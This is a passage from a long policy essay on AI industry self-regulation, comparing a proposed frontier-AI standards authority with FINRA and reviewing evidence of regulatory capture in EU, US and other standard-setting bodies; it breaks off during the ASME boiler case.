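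Other developers welcomed the idea. Altman called it "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'*. Within days the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, but it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan.

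Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding working-group meetings since July. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without government support, as the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported on September 14. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

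On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made public a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself.

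ETV Bharat, summarising the same report, names two people the companies approached about becoming chief executive. Sriram Krishnan had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar had directed the White House science office. Both know Washington well, which would help if the founders still hope for federal recognition. The reports don't include a budget. Hassabis suggests in his essay that companies would supply most of the money, but he was describing a body with federal oversight.

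In early December 2026, the authority was still best described as planned. OpenAI's September 15 statement, the clearest public statement by any of the three companies, confirmed work on a standards body but did not announce a launch, a board or a chief executive. Reports that the authority formally launched in October are unconfirmed.

### How the plan compares with FINRA

FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates, but federal law gives it much of its power. Nearly every broker that deals with the public must join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, who can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which can reject most of them and can rewrite existing ones on its own initiative.

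The by-laws of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Public governors can have no material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms.

FINRA's board has a public majority, but its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), gave the industry much more control. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded shares on Nasdaq, the market that NASD ran. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and investors paid the difference. In 1996, the SEC concluded that NASD had failed to police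 its dealers and that they had undue influence over its regulatory work. NASD agreed to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry.

The dealers had the expertise that the first premise describes and understood the quoting habit better than anyone, but two outside economists exposed it, using price data. The case concerns prices rather than safety, but it shows that knowing about a problem does not guarantee that an industry-run body will act on it.

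NASD's later record, under the public majority, is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, it received several warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud eventually cost investors about $7 billion. Its staff did not pursue the warnings effectively, partly because they doubted they had jurisdiction over his certificates of deposit. But the SEC, a public agency, appears to have been no better at stopping him. Its inspector general later found that SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

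Critics also complain that FINRA lets bad brokers keep working. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many of those found work at another firm within a year. The study also counts slightly in FINRA's favour, because its data came from FINRA's public register. No comparable register exists for AI incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns of "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest while keeping the same title.

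Brokerage firms complain that FINRA has too much power. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI authority with legal power to block a release would face the same objection, and a stronger one if no government agency oversaw it.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Planned authority, as reported in September 2026 |
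|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry | Independent majority, according to Axios | Not reported |
| Membership | Required by federal law for nearly all brokers | Voluntary testing at first, later required for US release | No law requires it |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, details open | No government oversight |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |
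| Funding | Members' fees and fines | Mostly industry | No budget reported |

As planned so far, the authority would be private and set standards, like FINRA, and would probably be funded the same way. Unlike FINRA, it would have no supervising agency and no compulsory membership, so a developer that disliked a standard could leave. Nobody outside the working group knows whether it will have a public majority.

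Adding the missing features would sacrifice some of the speed claimed in the fourth premise. The SEC can take up to 240 days over a contested rule. If the board's supervisor took that long, a board that revised its tests every quarter could be two revisions ahead of it. The supervisor could instead approve the method once and let the board update individual tests within it, but the companies would still have to accept a government veto over the method.

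### Objections from rivals and the public

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers on September 13 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate", he said, according to The Straits Times. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through compliance costs, according to AI Central.

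Hassabis's proposal partly addresses these objections. It would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and any company could join the top group by building a good enough model. The exemption addresses the complaint about costs but not Gomez's question about who writes the rules, because the standards body would also choose the benchmarks that determine who is exempt. Hassabis told Axios that frontier status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If government buyers came to expect that status, exempt companies would lose contracts even though they saved the cost of testing.

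Government oversight is the companies' best protection against the charge that they are a cartel. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down are limiting supply, whatever their motive, and courts have punished private standards bodies for less. If a public agency supervises the agreement and can overrule it, someone is at least responsible for asking whether safety requires it. The September version removed that protection. The companies can fairly answer that they first asked for government oversight and the White House did not provide it.

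Meta objects to any common body. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to ETV Bharat, Meta thinks that neither a private nor a public body should govern AI safety and that each company should answer for its own products. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

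Meta is right that a company knows its own products best. Hassabis replies that developers are in an intense commercial race and are not giving themselves time to manage the risks. A company that spends a month on testing may lose customers to one that spends a week, so each has a reason to test less than it would if all were bound by the same standards. But this reply holds only if every company is bound. If Meta stays out of a voluntary authority, the members will still be under pressure to cut testing, because Meta can test for less time than they do.

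Civil society groups object for almost the opposite reason, that the plan leaves too much to the companies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could play a narrow part in governing AI but argues that it cannot replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi supports the July proposal as better than nothing but makes a similar point, writing "You need an SEC to your FINRA", meaning a government regulator to oversee the industry's own body.

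Some of the critics thezvi collects go further. Connor Leahy, who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, opposes giving the industry any regulatory power. Eli Tyre asks whether a company could avoid review by keeping a model internal and using it to build more powerful ones. The proposed 30-day review leaves this gap because it begins with a planned release. A company-run board would have especially little reason to close it, since internal use is where its members would least want outsiders.

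The companies do not dispute the need for public oversight. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models, and OpenAI had already called for a stronger CAISI in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. They disagree with Steele about what to do in the meantime. A private authority could develop tests that a public agency later takes over. It could also give legislators a reason to wait, and by the time they acted, the companies' tests might be the only ones in use.

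### The White House accord

Five days after the plan for the authority became public, its three founders joined Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a different arrangement with President Trump. The White House accord of September 29 creates no shared body to write rules. Under its 308-word text, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, empower an internal team to verify its safety measures, accept an independent external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. AI Central notes that the text uses "should" throughout and sets no penalties. It originally set no deadlines either, but the signatories agreed on some in early December.

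The accord takes the case for company expertise to its limit by having each developer write rules for the systems it knows best, with no competitor or official able to outvote it. This is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign it while opposing a common standards body.

When each company sets its own rules, nobody can compare the results. One company might fail a model that gives novices a 10-point advantage in the biological test, while another allows 20 points. If each followed its own procedures, both companies' auditors could report that the controls worked. The public would have to read both sets of rules to find out which model was more dangerous.

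AI Central argues that the accord is a way for the largest companies to write future law. According to the accord, its measures "may make sense to codify". The signatories already have the safety teams and committees it describes, while smaller developers would have to build them. That cost is a reasonable concern, but a legislature could exempt small companies, as Illinois would with its revenue threshold. A greater risk is that Congress could copy the four procedures without any measure of how safe a model must be.

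Congress had other options. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. If the planned authority opens in early 2027, the accord's auditors could use the authority's testing standards to compare companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably agree to that, but the accord Meta and Nvidia signed lets them refuse.

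## How companies influence standards with or without a majority

A company with no vote can still shape a standard by writing the first draft, supplying the test data, paying some of the experts or threatening to withdraw. Critics call the result regulatory capture, a lasting shift of public rule-making towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. Both sides of the argument over AI standards make this charge, though it is hard to prove. Opponents of self-regulation direct it at company-run boards, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it to argue against a central government regulator.

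### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss give a widely used academic definition of regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They use the term only for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, they wanted a more precise definition because most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to show what caused it.

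Suppose a board raises the threshold in the biological-weapons test from 10 points to 20 after AI companies ask it to. To prove capture, a critic would first have to establish what the public interest required, using something other than her own opinion of the right threshold. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. If the law forbids models that give novices "substantial help", the critic can argue that 20 extra workable plans per hundred people is substantial. She has much less evidence to cite if the standard is purely voluntary, because there may be no statute that defines its purpose.

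She would then have to show that the new threshold moved away from that interest, and it might not have. If biologists had found that the judges were passing plans that would fail in a laboratory, a 20-point gap on paper might be only 10 points in practice, and the higher threshold would protect the public as well as the old one was meant to.

The last step is to show that the companies caused the change. Showing that they wanted it isn't enough, since the governor who appointed the board may have wanted it too. Earlier drafts, minutes and the recollections of people who attended the meetings would all help, so secrecy makes capture hard to prove or rule out.

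By this test, lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, and it may fail or even improve the rule. A company engineer who persuades the board to shorten an unworkable month-long trial has influenced the standard, perhaps for the better. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study of American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues stress that regulators need companies' technical knowledge. Scholars disagree about whether bribery and promised jobs count as capture. *Regulatory Capture*, a law journal article, treats both as corruption, not capture, while Wei and colleagues count the movement of officials into industry as one way capture happens.

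The evidence on AI standards is easier to judge if we separate three claims. Presence means that company people took part, influence means that the text changed because of them, and harm means that the change left the public worse protected. Most of the evidence is about presence. This is an old problem in the field. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter quote a 1974 complaint that research on capture had not been systematic.

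### From Stigler to cultural capture

The economist George Stigler began the modern theory with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can give politicians the votes and money they need, and in return it may get subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new competitors or restrictions on rival products. Stigler tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railway freight travelled short distances, because trucks competed most directly with trains there.

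The theory explains why a small group can beat a much larger one. Suppose a stricter biological test would cost four developers $25 million a year each and would be worth $1 a year to each of 200 million people. The test is worth having, because the public would gain $200 million a year and the developers would lose $100 million. But each developer has reason to spend a few million dollars fighting it, and no member of the public will read a 90-page draft standard for $1 a year.

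AI fits this picture fairly well, because a handful of companies build the most capable models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast innovation, concentrated resources and a gap in knowledge between companies and officials make capture more likely. Stigler's theory is best known for predicting rules that keep competitors out, and Cohere's Aidan Gomez suspects the leading American developers of seeking such rules. Later scholars also used "capture" to describe rules that are too weak or that nobody enforces.

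They also identified more causes. Stigler's version is now often called material capture, because it works through money, votes and jobs. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies send a regulator so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. The law professor James Kwak added cultural capture in a 2013 essay on the financial crisis. He argued that officials may come to see the world as bankers do because they share a background, know the same people or admire the bankers' success. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought something similar happens with AI, because politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Cultural capture is the hardest kind to prove, since an official may agree with a company because it made a good argument.

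### Routes to influence

Most standards begin with a document someone has already written. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in European AI standard-setting, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a committee often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so those who already have an internal policy can frame the standard. For the biological test, a developer might submit its own procedure, with a 20-point threshold and an afternoon's access to the model. A member who preferred 10 points would have to propose an amendment and persuade the others. If the committee works by consensus, a few objections to her amendment may be enough to keep the original number. Few people take part in drafting, too. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow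 its drafts and at most five write them.

The committee then needs evidence, and the developers hold most of it. A developer might run six pilot trials and share accurate results from only the two in which novices did well with only a search engine, which would make the model's extra help look small. In nine of their 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues heard concern about companies managing information this way. Only one interviewee mentioned the flood of material that Wagner described.

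Attending meetings for years takes money. If an engineer costs her employer €150,000 a year and spends half her time on a standard, a company that places one such engineer in each of seven national delegations spends €525,000 a year. According to the European Commission, the EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards. An expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that he had seen people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, and later realised that they all had the same line manager. In a body that counts support by country, their agreement would look like a broad consensus.

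A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support experts who already sincerely agree with them, so a company can gain influence through funding without changing anyone's mind. Those experts then have more time to publish, travel and sit on committees than colleagues who disagree. A panel may therefore be made up of honest experts whose views are unrepresentative of their field. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reported that at least nine of the academics and civil society members on an earlier EU expert group came from institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These ties are evidence of only an indirect company presence, because a university the size of TU Munich has thousands of staff who receive none of the money.

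A company that hires former officials gains their contacts and knowledge. The practice can also affect officials still in office who expect to look for a job in the industry. The best-known AI case is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral and lobbied to spare it from parts of the AI Act. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. One think-tank expert expected more of them once AI rules existed, because the people who wrote the first rules would be "highly sought after".

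Companies can also influence a voluntary scheme because they are free to leave it. If five developers have joined and two say they will quit over a 10-point threshold, the board may accept a 20-point threshold to keep all five. The two companies need no board seats to have this influence, and they may never have to state the threat openly. The strength of the threat depends on what happens to a company that leaves. A developer that left the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face no legal penalty, whereas one that ignores a European standard still has to comply with the AI Act.

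### Interviews, news reports and public comments

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
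| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but they worried about how much influence companies had, and mainly expected that influence to produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors.

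The study shows what informed outsiders believed about influence. The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random or approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. In early 2024, no interviewee suggested that companies were trying to shape the institutions that govern AI, as distinct from the rules, but by September 2026 three developers were designing a standards body of their own. One interviewee dismissed the idea that developers wanted regulation to protect their market because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true.

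In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and their choice of articles affected what they found. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that members of a research group had collected, but in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Their most common mechanisms included disregarding existing laws, which is different from capture because a company that breaks a rule has not necessarily influenced it. The articles were also difficult to classify. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article agreed completely on 21 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common on 35.

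*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, as the theory of information capture holds, their comments should have contained more of it. But among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers concluded that public comments alone give little support to the theory.

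This finding is narrow because the researchers counted citations and set aside reports attached to the comments. The count would miss a developer's unpublished test results or a private meeting. The researchers also measured what people submitted without tracing what officials did with it. Earlier research on that question, which Tran and colleagues review, is divided. Some political scientists have found that businesses have more influence than others on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of cases.

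### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

Europe is a better place to test for capture, because the AI Act gives critics the independent statement of public interest that Carpenter recommends. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is turning those requirements into standards.

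CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else attended a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles. It added people named in others' posts and a few from conference pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (together 55%). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).

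The sample is large but incomplete. The Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300. If the true number was 300, the corporate and consultancy share could have been anywhere from 26% to 78%, depending on who was missing from the sample. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to advertise their membership. But consultants may have more reason to do so than civil servants, because mentioning the committee on their profiles can win them clients.

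The European Commission (2025) replied that members can see the list on an internal platform, and that anyone who wants access can ask to take part through a national standards body. It acknowledged that industry still made up most participants, and called this a functional feature of highly technical work. It added that civil society was better represented than in standard-setting for other safety laws.

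Later in 2025 the Commission appeared to change its position. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, had opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy and imbalance. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited an unpublished questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The reply does not include a response rate, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

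Both claims could be true of the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 24 consultants as industry, but many consultants might describe themselves as independent. Reclassifying them lowers industry's share from 55% to 38%. Whether they should count as industry depends on who pays them, which they do not have to disclose. Some of the campaigners' sources said that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

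The national committees matter more than this dispute suggests, because national delegations cast the votes on draft standards. Some national bodies publish their members' names, so these figures do not depend on LinkedIn.

| National AI committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
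| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee has agreed, but people in this role usually have more time than others to argue about what that position should be. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests may speak at JTC 21 but not vote. But the small-business organisation runs the working group that drafts two of the most important standards, on risk management and quality management.

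The best evidence that companies influence standards, rather than just take part in writing them, is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. A Microsoft employee had edited it, and according to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committees, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's standard for quality management. The problem was that the international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh the danger to someone's rights against its own lost profit, while the Act addresses risk to the person.

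JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 too and ruled it unsuitable. The companies influenced the agenda, and the argument took more than a year, but they did not get the standard they wanted. Their attempt seems to have failed, and a public authority with the power to refuse a standard helped to stop it.

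Delaying the standards can also do harm, because the Act's requirements are too general for a company or an inspector to know exactly what to check. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had moved the date into 2026. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected companies of stalling. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gave more ordinary explanations: the complexity of the subject, short deadlines, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in the history of European standard-setting.

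In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. It may also increase the companies' influence, since the experts who were already active were disproportionately those whose employers could afford to have them take part.

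At the end of May 2026, the European Commission still expected the first standards that year, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission will review each one before deciding whether to list it in the Official Journal. Nobody can show whether JTC 21 has harmed the public until outsiders can compare a finished standard with the Act.

In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a colleague named Shaw argue that the European Commission itself should take charge of standards on politically disputed digital products, through what the AI Act calls common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for now. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The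 Commission thinks the committee needs those employees.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office instead appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

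The companies had no votes and did not control the drafting, but they had separate access to the chairs, who held workshops that only developers of general-purpose models could attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the companies would do most of the work there, and returned to the subject in *Coded for Privileged Access*. There was a reasonable case for the workshops, because the chairs had to know what developers could measure, and companies might not discuss their security in front of 1,000 people. But if a developer told the chairs that a test was impossible, nobody from outside the industry was there to disagree.

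Outsiders could follow how the drafts changed. The first, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could choose to consider. The final code of July 2025 requires developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires them to consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. Birhane and colleagues write that the code was weakened at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. That describes the third draft well, but the final code restored part of what that draft had removed.

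This case comes closer to proof of capture than the others. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, which gives an independent measure of the public interest, and the third draft moved away from it. Company influence on that draft is plausible but so far unproven. The change suited the companies and followed their private workshops, but EU leaders were also calling for simpler technology rules at the time, and the chairs may have concluded that discrimination depends more on how someone uses a model than on the model itself. Minutes of the workshops could help settle the question. Any harm from the change depends on how seriously developers look for risks to rights that the code does not name.

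The companies could also refuse to sign the code. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. The chairs must have known while drafting that a code without signatures would fail, which gave every large developer some bargaining power. That power was limited, because the Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs.

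### The NIST consortium

The United States has tried a more open design. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, set up a consortium to advise it on measuring AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, including companies and universities. In 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping the word "safety", and invited more organisations to join, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Any organisation with relevant technical capabilities may apply, and NIST selects members on a first-come, first-served basis.

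Taking applicants in order prevents officials from choosing only their friends, but it favours organisations with staff who watch for announcements. FedScoop mentions no limit on any interest category, such as the one-third limit in ANSI's rules. If 30 AI companies apply on the first morning and a patients' group hears about the openings a month later, the companies are ahead of it in the queue.

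Membership also reveals little about who does the work. The consortium now has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security, where something like the biological-weapons test might begin. Someone has to write the first draft in each group, but FedScoop found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot tell whether five companies wrote everything or 280 members contributed equally. The new name and scope followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which makes the White House the most visible influence on the consortium so far. Companies may have wanted the same change, but there is no public evidence that they caused it. The public record shows that companies belong to the consortium, but not whether they have influenced its work or caused any harm. Publishing the minutes, the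 drafts and the name of whoever proposed each change would help outsiders find out.

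## What industry-controlled boards have done in other fields

AI standards bodies are too new to have much of a record, but drug committees, licensing boards and engineering societies have made similar decisions for decades. Some publish how each member voted, and others had to hand over their letters in court. These records sometimes show whether industry members changed a decision and whether anyone was harmed as a result, which the evidence on AI mostly cannot show.

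### Financial ties and votes on drugs

The best evidence on individual members comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When a company wants to sell a new drug, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 15,739 such votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had declared financial ties to an affected company with members who had none.

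Members with ties only to the drug's maker had odds of voting in its favour about 1.5 times as high as members without ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, the odds were about five times as high. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of supporting a drug, these ratios imply a 60% chance for the first group and 83% for the second. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members without ties.

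Biases of this size could change a board's decisions even if the companies lacked a majority. Suppose seven members vote independently on the 10-point threshold for the biological-weapons test, and each has an even chance of supporting it. The board adopts the threshold half the time. If three members lean towards it as strongly as the first group of FDA advisers, that rises to about 59%, and if they lean as strongly as the second group, it rises to about 80%.

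Pham-Kanter could not assign financial ties at random, so her results don't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company is more likely to invite a doctor onto its advisory board if she already thinks well of its drugs. This may not matter much to someone choosing a committee, since the tie helps predict the doctor's vote either way. It matters more to someone deciding whether to make her give up the money, because giving it up would not change a view she already held.

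An earlier study, published by Peter Lurie and colleagues in 2006, examined 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. It found that some types of conflict were weakly related to votes, but that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the overall result at any meeting. Both studies could be right, since two biased members make no difference to the outcome if a committee votes 11 to 2 for a drug.

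Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, later studied the members meant to represent patients and consumers. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that an organisation had no such donors if they could not identify any.

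The study did not test whether these ties affected votes, but it shows that a person in a public seat can have indirect ties to the industry, often without the audience knowing. California's July draft would have allowed the same kind of ties for the holder of its civil-society seat.

### The backgrounds of accounting standard-setters

Members may also favour a kind of standard because of their past work, even if the industry no longer pays them. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2012) studied the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules. It compared the professional and political backgrounds of the board's members, and of the officials who supervise the board, with the standards the board proposed.

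Allen and Ramanna looked at two qualities that accountants want in a figure, reliability and relevance. Suppose a company paid $10 million for a building in 1990 and could probably sell it for $40 million today. The purchase price is more reliable because anyone can check the contract. The current value is more relevant to an investor, but somebody has to estimate it. Allen and Ramanna found that board members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that gave up reliability for relevance, partly because they tended to prefer "fair value", which records assets at roughly their current sale price. Members affiliated with the Democratic Party showed the opposite tendency, but only when the analysis left out financial backgrounds.

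The FASB has had only five or seven members at a time, so the finding rests on a small number of people. The finding held when the researchers dropped any one of them. Timing is a harder problem. Members from finance became common only from the 1990s, when fair value was also gaining support elsewhere, so some of the shift toward fair value might have happened with other people on the board.

The study is evidence of influence more than of harm, since many accountants sincerely think that fair value serves investors better. But the influence persisted even though FASB members work full time and must cut their ties with former employers, which is as much as ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can require. Similarly, former company engineers on an AI board might prefer automated benchmarks to a laboratory trial because they have used benchmarks throughout their careers, and making them sell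 their shares would not change that preference.

### Licensing boards run by practitioners

American states have given regulated groups a majority on the boards that regulate them far more often than AI proposals have. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examined the statutes behind all 1,790 state boards that license occupations, from medicine to auctioneering. The law requires 1,515 of the boards (85%) to have a majority of members licensed by the board itself. For 1,239 boards (69%), that majority must hold the same type of licence. Most of the 1,790 boards can write rules as well as apply them.

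She also read hundreds of meeting minutes from more than 80 boards and found that practitioners often had more control than the statutes gave them. Maine's board for radiologic technology should have had four licence holders among its nine members, but five seats were empty and three of the four remaining members held licences. New Jersey's six-seat court-reporting board sometimes met with only two people present, both court reporters, who formed a quorum and made decisions for the whole board.

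California's Board of Accountancy is especially relevant because SB 813's June draft would have given the board's president a seat on the AI commission. The board's statute does not give accountants a majority, but they had one at every meeting whose minutes Allensworth could find online, and only public members ever seemed to miss meetings. Some other boards' statutes limit what public members can do. In South Carolina, the dental board's lay member may not vote on the examinations that decide who can become a dentist.

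Professional associations can control appointments too. Slivinski (2022) found in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that in dozens of states, the law requires the governor to choose some board members from a list that the occupation's association draws up. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which published his study, campaigns against licensing rules, but anyone can check his finding against the statutes.

Allensworth's census is a nearly complete record of who sits on these boards, but it does not compare the decisions of the 1,515 boards with those of the other 275. She cites an estimate that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year. That figure covers all licensing, including some rules that boards with a public majority might also have adopted. The minutes came from about 5% of boards, which she did not choose at random, so they show that empty public seats are a problem but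 not how common the problem is.

### The boiler letter

A lawsuit over a boiler part shows how a member can turn a seat into an advantage for her employer, which statistical studies of this kind rarely do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted by the time of the case. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that shut off the fuel when the water fell too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to its competitor Hydrolevel, whose device included a short time delay.

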